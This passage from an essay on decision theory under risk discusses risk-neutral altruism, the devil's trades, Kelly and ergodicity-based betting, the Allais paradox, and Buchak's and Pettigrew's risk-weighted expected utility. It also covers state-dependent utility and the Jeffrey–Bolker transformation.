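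Preferences might instead be judgements that one option is better than another, but an agent should sometimes choose against such a judgement. Suppose it is 51% confident that A is better than B by one unit, and thinks that otherwise A is worse by 100 units. It should choose B even though A is probably better, because A is about 48 units worse on average. Wedgwood concludes that the agent's expectations of goodness should guide its choice, and that preferences and the utilities that measure them are then superfluous.

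Constructivists who treat preferences as patterns in behaviour can resist this argument. Wedgwood sets their interpretation aside because he thinks rationality is a property of real mental states, but they need not agree. More importantly for the coin game, he concedes that it seems reasonable to be cautious about any good we can describe without first having a theory of rational choice, for example by taking 100 units for certain over an even chance of 0 or 201. He therefore concludes that rational agents must maximise the expectation of a special kind of value, which he calls choiceworthiness.

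An agent could accept all this, believe that every dollar is equally good, and still doubt that every dollar adds the same choiceworthiness. To settle this, it would probably have to consult its judgements about gambles, including the judgement that going all in is absurd. To justify risk neutrality, realists therefore need a reason to think that equal amounts of a good should have equal weight in a gamble.

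### The altruist's bet

A charity has $1 million and can cure people of a fatal disease for $5,000 each, so it can save 200. Someone offers to double its budget with probability 0.51 and take everything otherwise. If the charity accepts, it has a 0.51 chance of saving 400 people, or 204 on average. Money becomes less useful to a person who already has plenty, but the 400th patient has as much to lose by dying as the first. If each life saved counts the same, value is linear in the number of lives saved and the bet is favourable.

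If the charity makes ten such bets in a row, it has a 1 in 840 chance of saving 204,800 people and otherwise saves nobody, so the expected number saved is 244. This can be better for every patient than not betting, even though it looks as bad as going all in on the coin. Suppose that exactly 204,800 people have the disease and the charity chooses at random whom to treat. Each patient's chance of a cure is 1 in 840 if the charity makes all ten bets and 1 in 1,024 if it makes none. Refusing to bet makes the charity less likely to fail but lowers every patient's chance of survival, so any patient who wants to live should want it to make all ten bets.

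This is the reason for risk neutrality that Wedgwood's argument lacked. It is closely related to Harsanyi's assumption that social judgements should follow individual ones when everyone agrees. A critic can reply that the charity should care about how many people actually survive as well as each patient's chances, and that being almost certain to save nobody is bad in itself.

The charity should also bet less boldly if it can choose its stakes and play for as long as it likes. It should then stake about 2% of its money each time, because it would almost certainly end up with enough to treat everyone. Money beyond that would save nobody, just as winnings beyond the ceiling were worthless in Haghani and Dewey's game. Playing slowly has a drawback, however, if patients die in the meantime.

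Most charities also face diminishing returns. If a second $1 million would save only 120 more people, the bet would save 163 on average, so the charity should keep its money and save 200. Its utility is still linear in lives, but it is now cautious about dollars because the second million saves fewer people than the first.

Some effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money, therefore defend risk neutrality mainly for small donors. A donor might have $10,000 to give to a cause that already has $100 million. Even if the value of the cause's funds is logarithmic in their total, the best stake on a 51% coin is 2% of that total, or about $2 million, so the donor should bet the whole $10,000. This advice fails when too many donors bet on the same toss. Together, 200 of them would already stake $2 million, and a much larger group would do the cause more harm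 than good.

In the 2022 podcast episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, from Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen proposed a bet with no such limits to Bankman-Fried, then the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a prominent defender of taking large risks for altruistic ends. Cowen asked whether he would accept a 51% chance of creating a second Earth elsewhere and a 49% chance that everything would disappear, and whether he would keep playing. Bankman-Fried said he would, provided that the Earths could not interact, the offer was genuine, and the number of rounds was finite. After ten rounds, there would be a 1 in 840 chance of having 1,024 Earths, and otherwise nothing would be left.

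The argument from the patients' chances does not support this answer. The charity's bets improve every patient's prospects, but Cowen's game cuts the survival chances of people now alive to 1 in 840, and the benefits go to people who would otherwise never exist. Someone could therefore make the charity's bets and refuse Cowen's by denying that new lives make up for lost ones. They would have to deny this completely, because if a new Earth is worth even a thousandth of this one, an even chance of a million new Earths is worth about 500 times what we have now. The objection that nobody has the right to make such a bet on everyone's behalf concerns who may decide, not the shape of the utility function.

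After FTX collapsed in November 2022, the careers charity 80,000 Hours withdrew its endorsement of Bankman-Fried, whom it had presented as a positive example. His failure is poor evidence against risk-neutral altruism as a theory, because the money he lost included customers' deposits that he had no right to use.

### Explaining the reluctance away

An agent that overrules its reluctance should have some reason to think the reluctance is unreliable. Beckstead and Thomas suggest two reasons. First, people have trouble comprehending very large payoffs. Second, someone who hears of a tiny chance of an enormous prize in real life has good reason to suspect a trick or a mistake. That suspicion may still influence people's intuitions when a thought experiment rules out tricks and mistakes.

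For example, many people would rather save one person for certain than take a 1% chance of saving a thousand, although the gamble saves ten on average. The usual defence of the gamble is that it saves far more people over many repetitions. That defence doesn't apply to an agent that will choose only once, and it can fail even over many choices if they all depend on the same unknown fact.

A better defence is to describe the choice differently. Suppose the person saved for certain will be drawn by lot from the same thousand. Each of them then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of survival under the safe option and a 1 in 100 chance under the gamble. The gamble now looks clearly better, although the numbers saved and the probabilities haven't changed. If this description reverses someone's preference, their original preference for the safe option is weak evidence of what they value.

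*Kelly Criterion is for Cowards*, a post from March 2026, makes a similar argument about a person's own money. It describes an even-money bet that wins three times in four. Logarithmic utility implies staking half of one's wealth, which the author says strikes most people as insanely aggressive. The author thinks that stake is too cautious for most readers, because their future earnings serve as the kind of reserve that Lynn describes. Future earnings worth 20% of current wealth raise the stake to 60% of that wealth, and if they exceed current wealth, the stake rises to 100%. The author would go all in and concludes that "it's our intuitions that are wrong".

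In the comments, the author insists on deriving a betting policy from a utility function and never the other way around, which is the opposite of Demski's advice. But the author does not quite follow this rule. Another example in the comments compares being left with $10,000 for certain to a coin toss that leaves you with either $100 or $1 million. Logarithmic utility makes these equally good, and the author argues for a flatter curve because someone with a safety net should obviously prefer the coin toss. Here the author infers the shape of the function from a preference between gambles. The author may be right to trust that preference more than the common reluctance to stake half of one's wealth, but this is a judgement about which intuitions are reliable.

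Debunking also has a limited effect on the original case. A 0.6% chance of $102,400 is not hard to understand, so an agent can't easily attribute its dislike of the all-in strategy to the size of the numbers. When the numbers are too large to grasp, the same doubt applies to the belief that a million times as many lives is a million times as good.

### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas present a case in which keeping a linear utility function is hard to accept. Someone about to die has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then keeps offering new exchanges, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

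| Trades accepted | Years of happy life if the ticket works | Probability that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 1 followed by 100 zeros | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 followed by 1,000 zeros | 36.8% |
| 50,000 | 1 followed by 50,000 zeros | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks excellent, but someone who accepts all of them gives up a certain year of life and almost certainly dies that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of the value of uncertain prospects must be reckless, timid or intransitive. A reckless theory implies that for any certain payoff, however good, and any probability, however small, some finite prize is so large that a chance of winning it with that probability is better than the certain payoff. A timid theory implies that in some cases no increase in a payoff can make up for a slight decrease in its probability. If a theory is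 not timid, the devil can always make the next trade attractive, and if "better than" is also transitive, the last ticket must be better than the first.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Lifespan Dilemma* describes an earlier version of the problem, based on an argument by Wei Dai against unbounded utility functions. Yudkowsky noticed that anyone who rejects the final gamble must reject at least one of the attractive trades that lead to it, and admitted that the dilemma confused him.

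Expected value theory is reckless exactly when value has no upper limit, so an altruist who follows it and whose value is linear in lives must be reckless. Besides accepting the devil's trades, such an agent would rate some St Petersburg gambles above every prize they can yield. After playing one, it would swap its winnings, whatever they were, for another turn. Beckstead and Thomas also show that, on very weak further assumptions, a reckless agent must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any certain finite payoff.

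Revising the utility function does not remove the problem without creating another. Suppose the dying person values years logarithmically, with a utility of 0 for dying tonight, 1 for one more year and another 1 for each further tenfold increase. They should accept just under 1,000 trades and stop with a 37% chance of survival. But this function also fails in Yudkowsky's version, where each trade turns a lifespan of N years into one of 10 to the power N. As with Menger's games, only a bounded function is safe from every such offer, and a bounded function makes the agent timid.

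Timidity has its own problems. Suppose that 10¹⁰ years of happy life are already very close to the upper limit on value, and that an agent must choose between two gambles on a fair coin. The first gives either 10¹⁰ happy years or an hour of misery. The second gives either 10⁸⁰ happy years or an hour and one second of misery. A timid agent may have to choose the first, giving up an even chance of vastly more happy life to avoid an equal chance of one more second of misery. If the limit applies to the total value of the world, the importance of helping people out of extreme poverty could depend on how well things went in distant galaxies long ago.

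An upper limit on utility does not even stop small probabilities from dominating decisions. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians cannot quite rule out that its past was secretly horrible. If the past was good, the world is already near the limit and further improvements add almost nothing. An action that helps a few people only if the past was horrible could therefore be better than one that helps everyone only if it was good.

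Denying transitivity would avoid both recklessness and timidity, but an agent with cyclic preferences has no utility function to keep or revise.

How much an agent sacrifices by accepting a limit on utility depends on what it values. Limiting the value of one person's money sacrifices little, since nobody has much use for a second trillion dollars. Limiting the value of saving lives sacrifices more. For example, if the value of saving n people is n/(n + K), the charity should refuse its ten bets only if K is below about 934,000. The last of the 204,800 patients would then count for at most 67% as much as the first.

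## The case for changing the decision rule instead

If expected utility is the wrong way to combine values with probabilities, an agent could be right both that every dollar is worth the same to it and that staking everything ten times is absurd. Kelly thought a gambler should maximise the growth rate of capital instead, and the physicist Ole Peters has developed this idea into a general theory of choice.

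### Growth over time

Peters uses the example of a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 if a fair coin lands heads and by 0.6 if it lands tails. Expected wealth rises by 5% a round, so a player with linear utility should keep playing. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 0.9, so a player who gets equal numbers of each loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, someone who started with $100 has an expected wealth of about $13,150 and a median wealth of 52 cents.

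Peters objects that the expected gain of 5% is an average over many possible players, while a real person lives through only one sequence of tosses. Mathematicians call a quantity ergodic if its average over possibilities equals its average over time, and wealth in this gamble is not ergodic. Peters therefore tells the player to maximise the rate at which wealth would almost certainly grow over one very long sequence. In this gamble, the player does so by betting a quarter of their wealth each time. A head then multiplies wealth by 1.125 and a tail by 0.9, so one of each raises it by 1.25%.

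For the St Petersburg game, Peters arrives at the same formula as Daniel Bernoulli but claims to do so without an arbitrary utility function. Demski replies that the arbitrary choice remains, because a growth rate compares final wealth with initial wealth as a ratio, and using ratios instead of differences amounts to taking the logarithm. In Menger's game, where the logarithms of the prizes double, the growth rate is infinite too, so a player following Peters's rule would still pay almost anything for a ticket.

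Peters uses the logarithm for the same reason Kelly did, and that reason is better than Demski's reply suggests. Over a long series of independent bets, the average logarithm of the returns converges to a single value, while wealth does not. But a player with linear utility can accept this and still want to maximise expected wealth, so Peters's argument only persuades people who already care more about typical results than average ones.

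Peters's rule also differs from logarithmic utility, because the right measure of growth depends on how wealth changes. If every round adds $50 or takes away $40, regardless of the player's wealth, the gains add up and Peters measures growth in dollars. The player gains $5 a round on average and should accept. Someone with $100 who is offered a single toss that would leave them with $150 or $60 must therefore decide which kind of series the toss belongs to before applying the rule.

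The economists Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang replied to Peters in 2020 that expected utility theory assumes nothing about averages over time. It is a theory of single choices, so it applies equally to someone who will never bet again. They added that maximising long-run growth can be bad advice for a short-run choice. For example, under the growth criterion, losing $99 out of $100 for certain is better than taking a gamble that doubles the $100 but has a one in a billion chance of losing all of it. As with logarithmic utility, any chance of reaching zero rules out a gamble, even if the gamble will happen only once.

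### Ending up ahead, and the median

Phil, who writes on LessWrong as philh, makes a more modest claim in Baker's dialogue. He thinks Kelly betting does not mean maximising a utility function. Someone with logarithmic utility can work out the same stakes more simply, and Phil would rather not call that Kelly betting. Over a long enough series of bets, someone who follows Kelly's rule is nearly certain to end up richer than someone who bets differently. Phil finds this attractive although he doesn't believe he has a utility function, and if he had one, it would not be about dollars alone.

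In the ten-toss game, someone who stakes 20% each time finishes ahead of the all-in player 99.4% of the time and ahead of someone who stakes 10% about 63% of the time. Wanting to beat a particular rival is compatible with expected utility theory, because the agent can give a utility of 1 to finishing ahead and 0 to finishing behind. The theory does conflict with a general rule of choosing whichever option is more likely to leave one richer. Consider three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes:

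- A pays $2, $4 or $9.
- B pays $1, $6 or $8.
- C pays $3, $5 or $7.

If we draw the prizes independently, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each five times in nine. An agent that followed the rule would have circular preferences.

Ranking options by their median avoids these circles. It also requires the agent only to put outcomes in order, not to decide whether a second $100 is worth as much as the first. The median describes what an agent can expect with ordinary luck, and over a very long series of bets, no strategy's median grows at a faster rate than the Kelly strategy's.

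But median wealth is a poor reason to stake 20% over only ten tosses. The 20% strategy has the highest median, $122, among those in the earlier table, which all stake the same share at every toss. A player who varies the stakes can raise the median to about $372. Because the bets pay even money, final wealth under any strategy averages $100 when all 1,024 sequences are counted equally. The player can therefore arrange to have about $372 after 275 of the sequences and nothing after the rest. If those 275 include every sequence with seven or more heads and 99 of those with six, their total probability is just over one half.

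This strategy has a median of $372, three times Kelly's, but it bankrupts the player almost half the time. The median doesn't depend on how bad the worse half of the results are, so someone who rejected the all-in strategy because of the risk of ruin should not use the median as a decision rule.

### Allais's two choices

Kelly's stakes are not evidence against expected utility theory, since logarithmic utility fits them. In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices for which no utility function for money fits the common answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on rivals to expected utility theory gives a version with prizes in dollars instead of the original francs, which we can describe as a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

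| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, risky | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, safer | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Second choice, riskier | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

In the first choice, most people take the certain $1 million. In the second, most prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million.

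Suppose that someone with these preferences maximises expected utility. The first preference implies

u($1m) > 0.89 u($1m) + 0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0).

Subtracting 0.89 u($1m) from both sides gives

0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0).

The second preference implies

0.10 u($5m) + 0.90 u($0) > 0.11 u($1m) + 0.89 u($0),

and subtracting 0.89 u($0) from both sides gives

0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0) > 0.11 u($1m).

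The two results contradict each other. The derivation uses no assumption about the shape of u, so switching from linear to logarithmic or bounded utility doesn't remove the contradiction.

The preferences violate the sure-thing principle. Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option the agent takes, so by that principle they should not affect which option the agent prefers. Without those tickets, the two choices are identical.

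Mongin shows in *The Allais paradox* that Allais meant this example as an argument about rationality, about what he called the "rational man" and not the "real man", though economists have mostly used it as evidence about how people behave. Allais claimed that very prudent people choose this way and that some of them understand probability well, so he did not think they had made an arithmetic mistake.

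A prudent agent might reason that the risky option in the first choice introduces a chance of leaving with nothing when it could have been certain of a fortune. In the second choice, it will probably leave with nothing anyway, and one more losing ticket hardly changes that. A defender of the sure-thing principle will object that the agent has no reason to care about tickets 12 to 100. If it draws one of them, its choice made no difference, and if it doesn't, it faces the same gamble in both cases. Allais's side can answer that the agent must choose before knowing which ticket it will draw, and that it may reasonably care how an option's possible results are spread out. Under the sure-thing principle, this spread never matters, so defenders can't use the principle to answer Allais without assuming what is in dispute.

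Allais thought that utility measures something real and that an option's value also depends on its riskiness. His rule starts with expected utility and adds a term for how widely and how unevenly the possible results are spread.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two people prefer one cup of coffee to an even chance of two cups or none. One can't tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy it as much as the first, but needs a very large possible gain to give up a guaranteed cup. Expected utility theory has to represent both people by the same kind of utility function, in which the second cup adds less than the first. This misdescribes how much the second person likes coffee.

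Lara Buchak's theory represents the second person's caution separately from their utilities and degrees of belief, using a risk function r that determines how much weight an agent gives to the better results of an act. Briggs (2015), in a review of Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality*, explains that Buchak intends the theory as an account of ideal rationality, not as a description of how people choose.

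To find an act's risk-weighted expected utility (REU), we list its possible utilities from worst to best as u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on. Let p₂ be the probability of getting at least u₂, p₃ the probability of getting at least u₃, and so on. Then

REU = u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

The agent starts with the worst result and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that much. The function r never decreases and runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, this rule gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement with an even chance of happening counts for only a quarter of its full value, so the agent is cautious.

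We can apply this to Allais's choices by setting the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million at 0, 1 and 2 and using r(p) = p². The certain $1 million has a value of 1. The risky option has a 0.99 chance of yielding at least $1 million and a 0.10 chance of yielding $5 million, so its value is

0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901.

The agent takes the certain $1 million. In the second choice, a 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02, and an 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121, so the agent prefers the $5 million gamble. People commonly make both of these choices. With the same utilities, the riskier option has the higher expected utility both times, by 1.09 to 1 and by 0.20 to 0.11.

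Under r(p) = p², raising the chance of at least $1 million from 99% to 100% removes the last chance of leaving with nothing and adds 0.0199 to the weight of that prize. Raising the chance from 10% to 11% adds only 0.0021, less than one-ninth as much.

Buchak's rule also lets the agent in the coin game reject the all-in strategy while keeping its linear utility. With r(p) = p² and utility measured in dollars, staking everything ten times is worth $3.74 to the agent, although the expected wealth from doing so is $619. Staking nothing is worth $100, staking 10% each time about $101, and staking 20% each time about $99.

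However, the rule does not make a 20% stake on a single toss reasonable for an agent with linear utility. Staking b dollars on one toss is worth 100 − b + 2b × r(0.6), which rises or falls steadily with b, so the agent should stake everything if r(0.6) is above one half and nothing if it is below. With r(p) = p², r(0.6) is 0.36, so the agent should stake nothing. An agent that prefers staking 10% at all ten tosses to not playing would therefore refuse the tenth bet when it came. Such conflicts between a plan and a later choice are the most widely discussed objection to theories like Buchak's.

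Another objection concerns the Allais choices. Thoma and Weisberg (2019) argue in *No escape from Allais* that Buchak's theory applies only in what they call the "grand world" setting, where outcomes include everything the agent cares about, and that it has trouble producing the common Allais choices there. Winning $1 million for certain is not an outcome in this sense, because the winner doesn't yet know how their health or marriage will turn out.

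Suppose, for example, that an unrelated event has an even chance of adding 3 units to the agent's utility, whatever it wins. With r(p) = p² and the same utilities as before, the certain million is now worth 1.75 and the risky option 1.79, so the agent takes the risk. It still prefers the riskier option in the second choice, by 0.86 to 0.81, so the Allais pattern disappears. A much more cautious risk function, r(p) = p⁵, would restore the pattern, but an agent with that function would value an even chance of a prize at only a thirty-second of the prize. Buchak (2017) answered an earlier version of this criticism in two ways in *Replies to Commentators*, but Thoma and Weisberg reject both.

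### Pettigrew's restatement

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew thinks an agent can have all the preferences that Buchak allows and still maximise expected utility. He is reluctant to give up expected utility because he thinks that the value an agent assigns to an act should be the agent's estimate of how good the result will be, and that other rules give worse estimates.

Buchak's *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* illustrates the point with a fair coin. A bet on heads yields 100 units of utility or nothing, so does a bet on tails, and not betting yields 50. All three options have an expected utility of 50. A cautious agent with r(p) = p² values each bet at 25 and not betting at 50. If the coin lands heads, the expected utility estimates of the two bets are each off by 50, and the squared errors total 5,000. The cautious agent's estimates are off by 75 and 25, and the squared errors total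 6,250. The totals are the same if the coin lands tails, so the cautious agent's estimates are worse however the coin lands.

Buchak replies that the agent needs a ranking of its options rather than a forecast of their results. Its ranking here is sensible, because it chooses not to bet, and neither bet is sure to do better than that. She adds that a cautious agent would not weigh all errors equally, because it cares more about judging bad results correctly than good ones. She concedes that an agent that follows her theory can't be trying to estimate the values of its acts accurately in the ordinary sense.

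If Pettigrew's restatement works, the agent doesn't have to choose between accurate estimates and caution. In an early version, the blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), he assigns utilities to prizes together with the acts that produce them. Winning $1 million in a gamble is then a different outcome from receiving $1 million for certain. To find the utility of a prize won in a gamble, he multiplies the utility of receiving it for certain by the total weight Buchak's rule gives the prize in that gamble, then divides by the prize's probability.

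The table below shows the calculation for the risky option in Allais's first choice, with r(p) = p². The last column repeats it with every original utility lowered by 1.

| Prize in the gamble | Probability | Multiplier | New utility, starting from 0, 1 and 2 | New utility, starting from −1, 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.01 | 1.99 | 0 | −1.99 |
| $1 million | 0.89 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0 |
| $5 million | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

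The ordinary expected utility of the fourth column is 0.89 × 1.09 + 0.10 × 0.20, or 0.99, which is what Buchak's formula gave. The certain million still has a utility of 1, so the agent prefers it. Pettigrew shows that the method works for any agent whose preferences satisfy Buchak's axioms.

Pettigrew also answers Buchak's complaint that, with richer outcomes, any behaviour will fit some utility function. He ties each new utility to the utility of the same prize received for certain. The agent's preferences then determine a single probability function and fix the agent's original utilities except for their scale and zero point. Buchak had doubted that any restatement could be both consistent and this tightly constrained, but she grants that Pettigrew has found one.

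She still thinks that the new utilities don't measure anything recognisable. In the fourth column, winning $5 million in the gamble has a lower utility than winning $1 million in it, although the agent would rather have $5 million for certain than $1 million. The last column reverses this order, even though both columns represent the same preferences among options and the choice of zero point was supposed to be arbitrary. If there is a fact about which of these outcomes the agent prefers, the new utilities don't reliably show it. Pettigrew could settle on one zero point by convention, but the order of the outcomes would then depend on the convention.

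Buchak also objects that an agent choosing means to its ends should assign utilities only to the ends, whereas Pettigrew assigns them to mixtures of ends and means. Pettigrew replies with an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Someone can reasonably think it worse to kill a prisoner than to let a firing squad kill him, so the value of a result can depend on the act that led to it. Buchak could say that this holds only when the act matters morally, but Pettigrew sees no reason to exclude cases where the agent cares about risk.

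Part of this disagreement may be about what "utility" means. Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, thinks the wider dispute over redescription is largely verbal. Economists usually define utility over goods such as money, while many philosophers define it over everything the agent ultimately cares about, including safety and regret. On the philosophers' definition, someone who dislikes the all-in strategy because of its risk has learned something about their utility function and has no reason to change the decision rule.

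Pettigrew's theory can also distinguish the two coffee drinkers, because it includes how much each of them values one or two cups received for certain. In both theories, a prize contributes the product of its probability, the multiplier and its original utility to the value of an act. Buchak combines the multiplier with the probability and calls the result a decision weight, while Pettigrew combines it with the utility. The agent's choices are the same either way, so we can't tell from them whether its caution is part of what it wants or part of how it takes account of chance.

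## Whether probabilities and utilities can be told apart

An agent can also be cautious because of what it believes. The calculations so far assume the agent accepts the stated odds. If it doesn't, an absurd-looking strategy may come from a bad probability rather than a bad utility function, and the strategy alone doesn't show which.

### Two readings of a 10% stake

Suppose an agent stakes 10% of its wealth on each toss of the coin in the running example. We inferred earlier that such an agent has the utility function −1/w, but we assumed that it believes the coin lands heads with probability 0.6. It could instead have logarithmic utility and believe the probability is 0.55, since the Kelly fraction would then be 2 × 0.55 − 1, which is 10%. It might arrive at 0.55 by averaging 0.6 with the 0.5 implied by even-money odds, if it suspects that the odds reflect information it lacks.

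The difference matters to anyone advising the agent. After seeing a record of 10,000 tosses with about 6,000 heads, the doubter should be persuaded to stake 20%, but an agent with utility −1/w has no reason to change its stake.

Other bets can also separate the two agents. Take a coin with a stated probability of 0.9 that still pays even money. The agent with utility −1/w solves ((1 + f)/(1 − f))² = 9 and stakes 50%. The doubter moves halfway from 0.9 to 0.5, which gives a belief of 0.7, and stakes 40%, again half the Kelly fraction. Such doubt may explain the cautious gambler from earlier, whose half-Kelly stakes no single power function could fit. That gambler's preferences can satisfy the axioms if the gambler doesn't believe the stated odds.

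The test works only if we hold fixed both the form of the utility function and the way the doubter adjusts its beliefs. Suppose the doubter takes the geometric mean of the odds instead of averaging the probabilities. The stated odds of 9 to 1 and the market's odds of 1 to 1 then become 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75, and the doubter stakes 50%. A stated probability of 0.6 becomes about 0.55. At every stated probability, the doubter's stake is the same as that of the agent with utility −1/w. To tell the two agents apart, we would need another kind of choice, such as whether to stake 82% of their wealth or nothing on the 0.9 coin. The doubter would stake the 82%, and the agent with utility −1/w would stake nothing.

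Savage's theorem implies that such a choice always exists if the agents rank enough acts and each amount of money is worth the same to them however the coin lands. Under those conditions, a doubtful belief and a cautious utility function are distinct hypotheses that can lead to different choices. Doubt combined with linear utility does not adequately explain a 10% stake, because an agent with linear utility would stake 10% only if it thought heads and tails exactly equally likely, and then any other stake would be just as good.

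### Trading belief against desire

These tests stop working if the utility of money can depend on the state in which it arrives. Economists call this state-dependent utility.

Let p(s) be the agent's probability for state s. Choose any other probabilities q(s), as long as every state has a positive probability under both. Now multiply the utility of every outcome in state s by p(s)/q(s). Each term in the expected utility of an act is then

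q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × u(outcome in s) = p(s) × u(outcome in s).

Every act keeps its expected utility, so the ranking of acts stays the same. In a draft paper, *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, the philosopher Edward Elliott includes this swap among several ways of redescribing an expected utility maximiser.

In the coin game, an agent with linear utility that believes the chance of heads is 0.6 has the same preferences as one that thinks the coin is fair but values a dollar at 1.2 units after heads and 0.8 after tails. Over ten tosses these factors multiply, so a dollar is worth 6.19 units to the second agent if every toss lands heads and about 0.11 if every toss lands tails. To this agent, the all-in strategy offers a 1 in 1,024 chance of $102,400, with each dollar worth 6.19 units. Its expected utility is therefore 619, the same figure as before.

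An observer could therefore attribute the all-in strategy either to the agent's confidence in heads or to an unusual preference for money that arrives after heads. An agent that switches from one description to the other still goes all in. Its choices depend only on the product of probability and utility in each state, so it can choose differently only by changing that product.

Evidence doesn't make the two agents choose differently either. Suppose both learn that the true state lies in some set E. Each drops the other states and rescales its remaining probabilities to add up to 1, so the first agent divides every remaining expected-utility term by p(E) and the second divides the same terms by q(E). Dividing all the terms by a positive number doesn't change the ranking of acts, so the agents still agree on every choice.

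For example, Anna and Ben both have logarithmic utility, and neither knows whether a coin is fair or lands heads 60% of the time. Anna thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, so her probability of heads is 0.55 and she bets 10% of her money on heads. Ben is 90% sure that the coin is biased, but he gives money five ninths of its usual weight if the coin is biased and five times its usual weight if it is fair. Both possibilities therefore get a weight of 0.5 in his calculations, and he also bets 10%.

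If the first toss lands heads, Anna's probability that the coin is biased rises to 0.545 and Ben's to 0.915. Multiplying Ben's probabilities for the two possibilities by his weights gives a ratio of 0.508 to 0.424, the same as Anna's ratio of 0.545 to 0.455, so both now stake 10.9%. After thousands of tosses with 60% heads, their beliefs have converged. Both are almost certain of the bias and stake about 20%, and their choices have been the same throughout.

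### Dollars, yen and an operation

Savage's theorem avoids this ambiguity by assuming that utilities don't depend on states. Mongin's *La théorie de la décision et la psychologie du sens commun* (2011) examines axiom P3, which requires an agent to rank outcomes the same way in every state.

He illustrates it with Savage's example of a man making an omelette with five good eggs and a sixth that may be rotten. Suppose a rotten egg would disgust the man so much that he would no longer care whether he got a five-egg omelette or nothing. He would then rather win an omelette if the egg is fresh than if it is rotten, even if he were almost certain it was rotten. An observer who inferred his beliefs from this preference would be badly wrong. Mongin also reports a more serious objection, that P3 requires someone who might die to value a sum of money equally whether they live or die.

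P3 rules out the omelette case but not the swap, because it concerns only the order of the outcomes. More dollars can be better than fewer in every state even if each dollar is worth much more in one state than in another.

In 1990 Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed how much this matters with a case about currencies. Suppose that an agent thinks three states equally likely and values each yen the same in all of them. A dollar buys 100 yen in the first state, 125 in the second and 150 in the third. If we offer the agent only prizes in yen, it is indifferent about which state a given prize depends on, and we infer a probability of one third for each. If we offer only prizes in dollars and assume that a dollar has constant utility, we infer different probabilities:

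| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yen per dollar | 100 | 125 | 150 |
| Probability inferred from yen bets | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Probability inferred from dollar bets | 0.267 | 0.333 | 0.400 |

The last row shows each exchange rate divided by the sum of the rates, 375. Both sets of bets satisfy Savage's axioms. An agent that held the beliefs in the last row, and for whom dollars had constant utility, would make the same choices as this one in both currencies.

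If we mix the currencies, the agent prefers 110 yen to $1 in the first state but $1 to 110 yen in the others. Its ranking of outcomes therefore depends on the state, which violates P3, so Savage's theorem no longer applies. We still have to decide which currency, if either, has the same value in every state.

The same difficulty arises in the coin game even without foreign currency. Suppose an agent with $100 and logarithmic utility assigns heads a probability of 0.6 and has just staked $20 on it. The agent will have $120 after heads and $80 after tails, so an extra dollar matters 1.5 times as much after tails. Mongin describes a simple method of estimating a person's probability for an event by asking the most they would pay for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. This agent would pay only about 50 cents for such a ticket on heads, rather than 60, because its wealth already depends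 on the coin, even though the ticket itself is small.

The economist Robert Aumann raised a more personal version of the problem in a letter to Savage in 1971. A man's wife, whom he loves, needs an operation that she has an even chance of surviving. He would rather bet $100 on her survival than on a fair coin, because money will mean little to him if she dies. Someone applying Savage's method would conclude that he thinks she will probably live. If money would keep only a fifth of its value to him after her death, they would infer that he puts her probability of survival at five sixths.

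Savage replied that he considered the difficulty serious but defended his framework. He said the man should count having or losing his wife as part of the outcome, and be willing to rank even impossible combinations of outcomes and states. Savage admitted it might sound grotesque to say he wouldn't mind being hanged if it did no damage to his health or reputation, but he thought such language useful for bringing the danger of being hanged into the theory. He was willing to accept the problem until someone offered something better.

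Savage's reply works only if the man has settled preferences about outcomes such as having $100 and a living wife in a state where the operation kills her. Nobody can offer him a bet with that prize. Savage set out to infer beliefs from choices, but here he has to rely on what people say about choices no one could face.

### The Jeffrey–Bolker transformation

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a decision theory, first published in 1965, that doesn't use Savage's impossible acts. Its agent ranks propositions according to how welcome it would be to learn that they were true. If P is probability, V is value, and A and B can't both be true, then

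V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for this theory. Even when the agent's ranking satisfies all its axioms, the ranking usually doesn't determine P. For suitable numbers a, b, c and d, the following pair represents the same ranking:

P′(A) = P(A) × [cV(A) + d]

V′(A) = [aV(A) + b] / [cV(A) + d].

The new probabilities must be positive and sum to 1, and ad must be greater than bc so that the order of values doesn't reverse. The transformation works because P × V adds up over incompatible propositions, just as P does, so we can mix some of it into the probabilities and the result still adds up correctly.

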